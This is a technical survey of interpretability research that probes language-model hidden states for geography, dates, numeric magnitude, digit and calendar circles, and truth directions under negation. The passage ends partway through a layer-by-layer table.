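The spelling of a name can reveal its place or period, even to a reader who knows no geography or history. "Iowa's Dallas County" contains its state, and many New York names contain a borough or a street number. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how well spelling predicts places and dates by training regressions on counts of every run of two to four characters in each name, without a language model. The last column below gives the share of the variance not explained by spelling that the Llama-2-70B probe did explain, (R² − s) / (1 − s), where R² is the probe's score and s is the score from spelling.

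| Dataset | R squared from spelling | R squared from Llama-2-70B | Share of the remainder explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.89 | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 54% |

For world places, spelling alone accounts for two-thirds of the hidden states' score. The hidden-state probes still do much better than spelling, so Llama-2 has information that the names don't contain. For New York, the 70B model's score is within the margin of error of the spelling score, and the 7B model's is below it. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form detailed maps of individual cities, since the largest model had its best relative performance on New York. Garg points out that larger models may simply make better use of borough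 names and numbers.

Garg's baseline controls for spelling but not for country membership, because a model may have learned which country a place is in even when the name doesn't indicate it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses static word vectors as another baseline on the same kind of data.

So far, the evidence that language models represent locations within cities comes from models that had extra training. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tuned models on location inputs and used a nonlinear probe to predict coordinates within cities such as Los Angeles. The probe had lower errors on the tuned models than on the untuned ones, so some of the spatial structure came from the tuning.

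### Single neurons as decoders

Because a probe's weights are fitted to labels, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for similar directions in weights that Llama-2 had learned only by predicting text. They searched its feed-forward networks for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. They then projected the hidden states onto those weights and compared the results with the true coordinates and dates.

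Some single neurons decoded place or date fairly well for every kind of item in the datasets. The activation of one neuron in layer 19 of the 7B model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Setting this activation to a fixed value changed the decade that the model predicted for a work. Gurnee and Tegmark treat such a neuron's accuracy as a lower bound on how well the model represents the property, and the probe's accuracy as an approximate upper bound.

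The neurons are evidence against the directions being artifacts of the probe. But they don't settle the question about countries, since a neuron could add up country-membership features just as a probe could.

### Larger models, better and less even maps

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, applied the same method to the world dataset in a wide range of models, including GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, BERT and Llama-2. R squared rose steadily with model size in each family, and even tiny models produced a recognisable map. Size was not the only factor, since BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, matched a Pythia model three times larger.

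Larger models also have longer hidden states, which give a probe more weights to fit. To check whether this explained the trend, Godey and colleagues joined each hidden state to a copy of itself, and the scores fell slightly. But a linear probe can't compute anything from two copies that it couldn't compute from one, so this control doesn't show how adding distinct numbers would affect the scores. Shuffling the labels, as in the control tasks described earlier, would have been a better test.

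Errors were lowest around the latitudes of North America and Europe and high in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Places in countries mentioned more often in Pythia's training text had somewhat smaller errors, while the population of the place made no difference. Errors fell on every continent as models got larger, but they became more unequal between countries. For example, if one country's error falls from 4 to 2 and another's from 2 to 0.5, the first error goes from twice the second to four times the second.

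### States and decades inside the map

An ordinary probe can only test the quantity that the researcher chose. The method in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) instead searches over smooth functions of a date or location for those that a linear probe predicts best. These could include latitude, distance from the coast, or a function that peaks over Texas.

Modell applied the method to Gurnee and Tegmark's entertainment and United States data in Llama-2-7B. For release dates, the best function was almost exactly the year at every layer. For places, the best function was more predictable than latitude or longitude. He then rotated the top 32 place functions so that each was close to zero over most of the map, and many corresponded to single states. Rotating the date functions in the same way separated the decades.

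The rotation tends to produce local patterns, so some were likely to appear whatever the model stored, but it is not biased towards state borders. The result therefore suggests that state membership is linearly available in the hidden states, as the country objection requires. The model may well represent both membership and position. Gurnee and Tegmark guess that it represents a place as a combination of nearby reference points, at scales from continents down to cities.

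Models' answers to questions also suggest that their geographic knowledge is coarse. In *GPSBench* (2026), models given coordinates named the right country in 59% to 97% of cases, the right province or state in 26% to 73%, and the right city in 1% to 23%. Some of this drop is inevitable because there are far more cities than countries.

### Past and future

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, estimated which year language models treat as the present. They used prompts such as "In 1960 there", where continuing with "was" places the year in the past and continuing with "is" or "will" places it in the present or future. They took the first year for which the present and future forms became more probable than the past forms. Across 13 base models, this year fell within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average.

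They then used distributed alignment search, as Tigges and colleagues did for sentiment, to look for a direction behind the switch in OLMo2-7B, an open model. In layers 4 to 22, swapping the component along a single direction at the last token of the year was enough to control the tense. They found no such direction when they ran the same search on a randomly initialised model.

This direction may represent something narrower than a sense of past and future. In early layers, four-digit numbers from prompts unrelated to time worked as sources for the swap in over 90% of cases, so the direction responds to any number that looks like a year. It also isn't connected to everything the model can report about the date. When a system prompt stated a different current year, the models repeated that year 94.6% of the time, but the tense switch moved to match it only 1.7% of the time.

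*The Other Mind* (2025) found another sign of a reference point in models' judgments of how similar two years are. For most models, and especially the larger ones, the best predictor of these judgments was a distance measured from a reference year that the researchers had not supplied. Distances between years in the text corpus followed the same pattern, so the models may have learned it from how people write about time.

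A probe trained to separate past from future events could score well by detecting unfamiliar material, because a model's training data describes events before its cutoff but not later ones. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) showed in *Fresh in memory* how strong such a signal can be. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts in sequence, replacing 16,000 famous people's names with random strings so that earlier knowledge could not help.

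After a model was trained on six sets of people in turn, a linear probe distinguished people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people not used to train the probe. The mean hidden states of the sets lay along a line in the order of training. The direction from people absent from the model's training to people included in it gave the same order, and extra training on a set moved it further along the line. In an ordinary model, recent events tend to have had less coverage in the training text than older ones, so an apparent direction for dates could partly reflect the amount of coverage. Comparing equally familiar events from different years would help to separate date from familiarity.

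### Order in output embeddings

Probes need access to a model's hidden states, which companies rarely give for commercial models. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, instead used text embeddings, the single vectors that some commercial services return for a whole text. They chose a few pairs of texts from opposite ends of a scale, added up the differences between their embeddings to get an axis, and ranked other texts by their cosine similarity to it. This axis is a difference-in-means direction.

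With three pairs of State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019, the axis ranked the speeches by date with a Kendall correlation of 0.79 for a model from Voyage AI and 0.59 for OpenAI's ada-002. A correlation of 0.79 means that about nine in ten pairs of speeches were in the right order, and 0 means random order. Using only one party's speeches raised ada-002's score to 0.72 for Republican presidents and 0.80 for Democratic ones. The Voyage model's score rose to 0.87 for Republicans but fell to 0.71 for Democrats.

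On longer runs of news articles, from May 2020 to October 2025, the axis could order days between its example days but failed on days before or after them. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that it reflects changes in news topics during that period rather than time in general. The signal remained when they masked years, events and people's names, though they describe those checks as preliminary.

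With two pairs of examples, the estimated coordinates of famous places in a Google embedding model correlated with the true ones at 0.80 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The estimated position of the Statue of Liberty was far from New York, perhaps because it has replicas around the world or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words. In a separate test on longitude, the text for each city included its country, as in "Manhattan, United States", so the objection about countries applies directly to that test.

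## Reading numbers and numeric properties from hidden states

A model has to recall a year of death or a latitude when the text gives only the name of the person or place. The digits of a numeral such as "1902" are already in the text, so researchers test whether the hidden state also represents how large the number is. A few directions in the hidden state predict the model's answer well for recalled facts. For numerals, researchers have reported representations on an evenly spaced scale, on a logarithmic scale and on a set of circles.

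### Numeric facts about named things

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama-2-13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They covered six properties, including birth year, population and elevation, with 1,000 well-known people or places for each. They took the hidden state at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the model's layers, and looked for the directions that best predicted the answer.

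Their method was partial least squares (PLS). Principal component analysis ignores the target, so if the hidden states vary a hundred times more with profession than with birth year, profession comes first. PLS instead looks for the direction whose projection has the largest covariance with the target. With the hidden states as the rows of X and the target values in y, both with their means subtracted, the first direction is

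w = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖

The method then subtracts from X and y what the projection onto w predicts, and repeats the search on the remainder. After k rounds, it has k components and a regression on them.

If y is a yes-or-no label, the first PLS direction w points along the difference in means. The ridge regression direction also approaches w as the penalty grows, and each further PLS component moves the fit towards ordinary least squares. Using only a few components therefore avoids the very large weights that Emneby and colleagues found least-squares probes put on directions with little variance.

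With seven components, PLS predicted birth years with an R squared of 0.91. The R squared was at least 0.79 for every other property except elevation, for which it was 0.43. PLS had no predictive power when the answers were shuffled or the hidden states were replaced with random vectors. Two to six components usually gave 95% of the best score. Heinzerling and Inui compare this with the 50 to 100 principal components that Gurnee and Tegmark used, but warn that seven may not be a small number. Published estimates suggest that hidden states effectively fill only about 10 to 70 dimensions, though none covers these models.

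These regressions predicted the number that Llama-2 gave, right or wrong, so the score of 0.91 does not measure whether the model's answers were correct. Hidden states can also contain information about a number before the model writes any of it. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue, and their probe predicted the order of magnitude of the next number with over 90% accuracy. The probe was a neural network that read eight layers at once, so its accuracy is not evidence that a linear direction encodes the order of magnitude.

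Heinzerling and Inui also define what it would take for a direction to represent a quantity. A property has a monotonic representation along a vector u if, for any three entities with values q_h > q_i > q_j and hidden states x_h, x_i and x_j,

x_h − x_j = α_hj u and x_i − x_j = α_ij u, with α_hj > α_ij > 0

No real model satisfies this definition literally, because two people's hidden states differ in much besides their birth years. Heinzerling and Inui therefore test a looser version. They add growing multiples of u and check that the number the model states rises. The definition constrains only the order of values along u, so people born in 1900, 1950 and 1990 could be at 0, 1 and 3, or at 0, 2.9 and 3.

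### An even scale or a logarithmic one

Researchers disagree about whether language models space numerals evenly, so that equal differences take up equal distances, or logarithmically, so that equal ratios do.

| Pair | Distance on an even scale | Distance on a log scale (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 0.301 |
| 1,000 and 1,010 | 10 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.301 |

The effect of a reading error also depends on the scale. An error of 0.01 on a base-10 log scale is always about 2.3% of the number, or about 2 at 100 and 23,000 at a million. An error of 5 on a linear scale is 5% of 100 but only 0.0005% of a million.

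Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, provided the main evidence for linear encoding. They wrote 9,000 addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits and trained ridge probes on the hidden states of Llama-2 and Mistral-7B at each number's last digit. The correlation and R squared were very high at every layer, and a nonlinear probe did no better. The probes predicted log₂ x instead of x because the numbers covered such a large range, so "linearly" in the title means that the logarithm of a number is a linear function of the hidden state.

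The high R squared is also weaker evidence than it looks. The dataset has equally many numbers of each digit length, and by a simple calculation, length alone accounts for about 99% of the variance in log x. In these models each digit is a separate token, so length is easy to detect. At the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions fell into horizontal bands, one for each length, and they lined up closely with the true values only in the middle layers. Two other results are more informative. At every layer, fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the true number. But probes for the numbers in the question consistently beat probes for a random number with the same number of digits, so the hidden states carry information beyond length.

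AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured how numbers are spaced. They chose numbers clustered around powers of ten, projected the hidden states onto a single direction and fitted a growth rate β to the gaps between successive clusters. β is 10 if each gap is ten times the one before, as on a linear scale, and 1 if the gaps are equal, as on a logarithmic scale. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random letter strings matched in length to the numbers. The order columns give the rank correlation between position along that direction and the true order.

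| Model | Order, numbers (PCA) | Order, letters (PCA) | β, numbers (PCA) | β, numbers (PLS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

The first principal component gave values of β near 1 or below in every model. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that the scale is compressed and that PLS, a linear probe, misses the compression. But in five of the six models, the PLS values are also far below 10, the value for an even scale. By the paper's formula, a β of 2 means that position grows as x to the power 0.30, which is still strong compression. Only Mistral's PLS value is consistent with an even scale, and its standard deviation is 8.28. A bigger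 concern is that in Pythia and Mistral, meaningless letter strings fell into order almost as well as numbers did, so string length could produce much of the line. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first component barely ordered the numbers.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, argues that the linear and logarithmic findings are compatible because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. The mathematics is right. A straight line fits the logarithms of the numbers from 100 to 200 with an R squared of 0.99, but it fits those of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 with only 0.58. However, this does not explain the dispute, because Zhu and colleagues were already predicting logarithms, and for numbers of nine different lengths. The two groups' findings are closer than their titles suggest.

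Cacioli's measurements support the logarithmic view without training a probe, which could fit any labels on a set as small as his 26 numbers. He placed numbers from 1 to 1,000 in short sentences, measured the distance between every pair of hidden states, and tested whether plain or logarithmic differences between the numbers better predicted those distances. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, logarithmic differences accounted for 83% to 88% of the variation and plain differences for 14% to 32%. Logarithmic differences also predicted the distances better in all 16 later layers of both that model and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

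### Numbers that look alike

A probe or distance measure that seems to reflect the size of numbers could partly reflect how similar their digits are. For example, "231" and "331" differ by one digit but by 100 in value, while "331" and "357" differ by two digits but by 26 in value.

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They then predicted the ratings from the difference between the numbers' logarithms and from their edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one string into the other. Averaged over the models, the logarithmic difference alone gave an R squared of 0.608, edit distance alone 0.214, and both together 0.726. The two distances explain some of the same variation because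 numbers close in size often share digits.

Edit distance's separate score rose to about 0.31 when the models were told to treat the numbers as strings and fell to about 0.16 when they were told to treat them as integers, so context changes the mix of string and numeric similarity but doesn't remove it. In base 4, which is rarer in text, edit distance predicted Llama-3.1-70B's ratings slightly better than the logarithm did. Marjieh and colleagues also built a practical test in which a model had to choose the test tube closest in concentration to a target. With a target of 331 and options of 231 and 357, for example, similarity between the digit strings led to wrong choices.

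These figures describe models' answers. For hidden states, Cacioli estimates that the logarithm of the number uniquely explains 55% to 63% of the variation in distances, and the number of digits 8% to 15%. This split is close to the one in the ratings, but the number of digits is a crude stand-in for spelling, since it treats 231 and 331 the same as 231 and 978. Cacioli's 26 numbers were also mostly single digits and round values such as 30 and 500, so the set had few numbers that look alike but differ in size.

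### Magnitudes that models misstate

A model can fail to report a magnitude that a linear probe finds in its hidden states. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models answered 50% to 70% of the questions correctly, where guessing gives 50%. A linear probe on their hidden states picked the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, regardless of the values.

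The hidden states seem to contain the comparison as well as the two magnitudes. When Yuchi and colleagues compared the two magnitudes that a regression probe had predicted, accuracy fell to chance for numbers within about 15% of each other. The classifier, which read the last token of the question, did much better on such pairs in four of the seven models.

However, the probe had an advantage, because it was trained on labelled comparisons while the models were given only one worked example. Fine-tuning on the task raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%, so much of the gap reflects a lack of training on this kind of question. Adding the probe's error to the training objective raised the average further, to 95%, although one model got slightly worse.

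The same experiments give reason to doubt that there is a single direction for size. In Mistral-7B, a regression probe trained on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation had an R squared above 0.998 on the synthetic questions, with a median error of 2.3%. But a probe trained only on decimals scored 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation scored 0.34 on decimals. On numbers in scientific papers, where a numeral can be a measurement, a year or a citation, the median error was 19%.

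### Days and months on circles

A circle, which takes two directions to describe, can place every day of the week next to both its neighbors, but a straight line cannot. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, a linear probe trained to predict their numbers from 0 to 6 would still have an R squared of 0.66.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for such shapes without choosing a concept in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and inspected the part of the hidden state that each group rebuilt. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle, as did the days and months in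 Mistral 7B, though word statistics alone can produce such circles.

They count a shape as truly two-dimensional if no rotation splits it into two parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could count as two separate features under this rule, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle cannot, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

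To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B completed 29 of 49 day prompts and 143 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B 31 and 125. GPT-2 got almost none right, although it has the circles. They then fitted a circular probe, a pair of directions P that minimises

‖P h − [cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)]‖²

where α is the number of the day and h is the hidden state reduced to its top five principal components. For months, 12 replaces 7. To intervene, they moved the state to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average over all prompts. In early layers this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the angle mostly determined which day the model named.

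The experiment shows that position in this plane is enough to determine which day the model's answer is based on. Seven separate points would explain this as well as a continuous ring. Engels and colleagues had some evidence for a ring, since "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested for a ring more thoroughly in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found seven points instead. When they moved Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days.

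Clock times shifted the hidden state in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as far. Gupta and colleagues also collected nearly 50,000 web excerpts ending in the name of a day, and their hidden states clustered at the points for the seven days, with none in between.

### One circle for each digit

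As a number increases, its digits cycle from 9 back to 0, although the number itself does not repeat. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes that Llama 3 8B made when adding. For a sum of 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. These errors look like one misread digit, whereas noise in a representation of the number's size would produce near misses.

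Levy and Geva (2024) fitted a separate circular probe for each digit, which maps the hidden state to a point on a circle, and read the digit from the point's angle. On held-out numbers up to 2,000, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for other bases were usually no more than 20% accurate, and a single probe that placed the whole number on one large circle was right less than 1% of the time. Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999, so the digit representations do not simply come from tokenization.

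Levy and Geva moved a digit to the opposite point on its circle while the model completed prompts of the form "375 + 0 =". On a circle of ten digits, 2 is opposite 7, so changing the tens digit this way should give 325. The model gave the exact target 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and about half of its answers were close to the target. Moving the hidden state along a single linear direction for size gave the exact target less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but the low rate of exact results suggests that the model also represents the number in other forms, as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

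A hidden state can encode a number's size along a line and its digits on circles at the same time. The line gives the approximate size, with an error of a few per cent, but exact arithmetic requires the digits.

### Periodic features and addition

A digit circle is one example of a periodic feature. A feature with period T places the number n at an angle of 360° × n/T, so numbers that differ by T share a point. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) decodes numbers from periodic features at every layer of six models. Adding two numbers adds their angles. With period 10, 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. These add to 504°, which is 144° after a full turn. That is the angle for 4, the last digit of 14. A period of 100 gives the last two digits, and a period of 2 distinguishes odd from even.

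Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B also uses this mechanism for calendar questions, which changes how to interpret the circles that Engels and colleagues found. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than rotating six steps around the circle of months. At the last token, the sum appears at layer 18, while a circle of months appears only at layers 22 to 25.

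Swapping parts of hidden states between prompts confirmed this. When Feucht and colleagues moved the relevant part from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14 and never named a month. The model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high. Even when it had given the wrong month, as with "twenty months after October", the swap produced the correct sum of 30 in 63% of cases, showing that the hidden state held it.

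They also trained probes on plain addition prompts, for periods including 2, 5 and 10, and used the probes' directions to change the answers to questions about months, days and hours. The answers changed as intended, although this required an intervention ten times the normal size. In one feed-forward network, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, carried out the addition for all the tasks. This doesn't invalidate the earlier interventions, because Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the token naming the starting day, before any addition. The circle may store which day or month the prompt mentions, and later layers may turn that into a number.

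Number vectors can have a periodic pattern even when a linear probe can't read the last digit from them. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every system they examined, including GloVe, and even in how often each number occurs in text. They proved that such a peak is necessary for a linear probe to read the last digit but does not guarantee it. For example, suppose a model stored each two-digit number as the sum of its digits. The average stored value would rise steadily with the last digit, producing a peak at period 10, but 13, 22 and 31 would all be stored as 4, so no probe could tell them apart.

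In real models, too, a strong peak at period 10 does not guarantee that a linear probe can read a number's last digit. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had the stronger peak, but a linear probe for the last digit did no better than chance on it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on the transformer and nearly 100 on large pretrained models.

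## Truth directions tested on negation, new topics and rewording

A probe that separates true statements about cities from false ones may have learned something about truth or only about sentences of that kind. Researchers test this by applying the same probe to other statements without retraining it. Adding "not" is a good first test because it reverses a statement's truth value while barely changing its wording.

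### Inserting "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for Meta's LLaMA-30B. They used the same six topics plus 10,000 statements about capital cities, and kept the best of ten probes for each test. On affirmative statements about a topic left out of the training data, the probes did about as well as the originals. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

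The table gives accuracy at three layers, counted back from the end of the model. The probes in the "Negated" columns were trained only on affirmative statements about other topics.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, more training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
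| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

Five of the six scores in the "Negated" columns are below 50%, the score for guessing. A score of 37% means that the probes still picked up a signal but often reversed true and false. If LLaMA had failed to understand negated sentences, the probes should have scored about 50%.

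For the "more training" columns, Levinstein and Herrmann also trained the probes on the affirmative versions of the test statements and on negated statements about the other topic. The probes for negated facts, for example, had trained on the affirmative facts and on 550 negated company statements, but still scored at most 60.1%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in slightly different data.

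Levinstein and Herrmann had a similar problem with contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free method. They paired each plain statement with its negation, whereas Burns and colleagues had mostly used long prompts ending in "Yes" or "No". The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In two of the three layers, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 or 0.99 and negated ones 0.04 or 0.01, so it had mostly learned to detect "not". Subtracting each group's mean is meant to hide that difference. It would have hidden most of it from a linear probe, since both groups then have the same average projection on any direction, but this probe had a hidden layer of 100 neurons, which can pick up other differences, such as how each group's hidden states spread out.

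#### The conceptual objection

Better training data might fix the failure on negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it could ever make a probe track truth alone. A supervised probe needs labelled statements, so researchers leave out those that are vague, disputed or unsettled, such as "France is hexagonal". That removes many of the statements that could separate truth from common belief or verifiability, a limit that Marks and Tegmark later acknowledged in their own datasets. If a common mistake makes some labels wrong, a probe that tracks common belief will fit the labels better than one that tracks truth.

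Their second argument is that a probe could turn a model's hidden states into accurate verdicts that play no part in the model's own computation. They compare this to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster does well by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe the reversed predictions or trade on them. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt Harding's three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, which is the only condition that a probe's accuracy bears on. The model must also use the information, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong.

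The negation test controls well for topic, since the affirmative columns also come from topics missing from the probes' training data. It shows that these probes depended on polarity, but not that LLaMA-30B has no truth direction, because a different probe might have found one.

### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark built their datasets partly in response to this failure. In three sizes of Llama-2, they trained logistic regression, difference-in-means and CCS probes on one or two datasets, then averaged each probe's accuracy over all the datasets left out of training.

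Adding the negated city statements to the plain ones raised the average, mostly because of the gain on negated Spanish statements described earlier. More surprisingly, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements transferred better than probes trained on "larger than" alone, although neither dataset resembles the others in topic or sentence pattern.

A feature such as "the first number is larger" could explain the gain. It is present in every true "larger than" statement and absent from every false one, so a probe trained only on those statements may rely on it. The pattern reverses in "smaller than" statements, so the feature can't separate true from false across both kinds, and a probe trained on both has to rely on whatever else the true statements share. Marks and Tegmark argue more generally that pairing statements with their opposites cancels features whose correlation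 with truth changes sign.

Transfer also improved with model size. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison scored above 95% on Spanish statements with all three methods. Difference-in-means probes lagged behind the other two methods in the 7B model but caught up in the larger models. Larger models are themselves better at judging statements, but that doesn't guarantee that a fixed direction will transfer better between topics.

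If a probe trained on statements about numbers also works on statements about Spanish vocabulary, neither the topic nor the sentence pattern can explain its success. The probe could still be detecting how probable the text is, or some other property that true statements on both topics share.

### Two directions for truth

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negation by giving truth two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their model of a hidden state is

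h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is a mean, t_G is the general truth direction and t_P is a direction whose link to truth depends on polarity. For affirmative statements the two terms combine into t_G + t_P, so that sum is the direction that a probe finds when it trains only on such statements. For negated statements, true and false separate along t_G − t_P.

The algebra is the same as for truth and association in Llama-2. Projected onto the affirmative direction, true and false negated statements differ by

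2 (t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2 (‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

The probe therefore ranks negated statements correctly if t_G is longer and backwards if t_P is longer, whatever the angle between the two.

In a made-up example with μ = 0, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), the affirmative direction is (1, 2).

| Statement | τ | p | Hidden state | Projection on (1, 2) | Projection on t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
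| Paris is in Spain | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative direction separates the first two statements correctly but swaps true and false for the last two. The general direction gets all four right.

The table also shows what t_P might represent. The product τp is +1 for the two statements that mention France and −1 for the two that mention Spain, so the hidden state's position along t_P depends on whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of "not". This matches the association feature in Marks and Tegmark's account. The direction t_P doesn't separate affirmative statements from negated ones, although later papers often call it the polarity direction.

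#### How large the second direction can be

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested truth directions on negated statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. At layer 14 of 28, the direction from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, which averages the affirmative and negated directions, had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements.

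The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the cosine equals

(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²) / (‖t_G‖² + ‖t_P‖²)

which makes t_P about 1.6 times as long as t_G. At that layer, the hidden states reflected whether the parts of a statement belonged together more strongly than whether the statement was true.

These proportions suggest why a few negated training statements helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. If a share q of the training statements is affirmative, and true and false ones are equally common in both groups, the difference in means points along

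t_G + (2q − 1) t_P

An even mix of affirmative and negated statements (q = 0.5) removes t_P completely. If t_G and t_P are at right angles and t_P is 1.6 times as long, about 29% of the statements would have to be negated for the direction to rank negated statements correctly. The 550 negated company statements were about 3% of Levinstein and Herrmann's training data. Their probes were nonlinear and were trained on a different model, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

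Methods without labels are more prone to this problem. Vicidomini took pairs of true and false statements, some affirmative and some negated, and found the direction along which the differences within pairs were largest. That direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G, as the formula predicts, because the differences are multiples of t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P, and their largest shared component lies along whichever of t_G and t_P is longer.

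#### Whether the general direction is the last word

Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. A classifier built on this pattern classified simple statements as true or false with 94% accuracy. It was trained on a limited set of topics but also worked on new topics, new types of statement, and sentences ending in "!" instead of a full stop.

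The argument that splits the affirmative direction in two could also apply to t_G. Suppose every training statement is in English and the hidden state has another term whose sign depends on the language. In English data, this term would always vary with truth in the same way, so the estimate of t_G would include it, and the probe could fail on French. When a reader raised this possibility in an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger agreed that t_G might be a combination of other features and that only tests on many more kinds of data could make this unlikely.

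### The balance shifts from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues examined one layer of each model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each direction.

| Layer | Share along t_P | Share along t_G | AUROC on negated cities, probe trained on affirmative ones |
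|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.10 | near 0 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | in transition |
| 16 | falling | larger than t_P | high by the middle layers |

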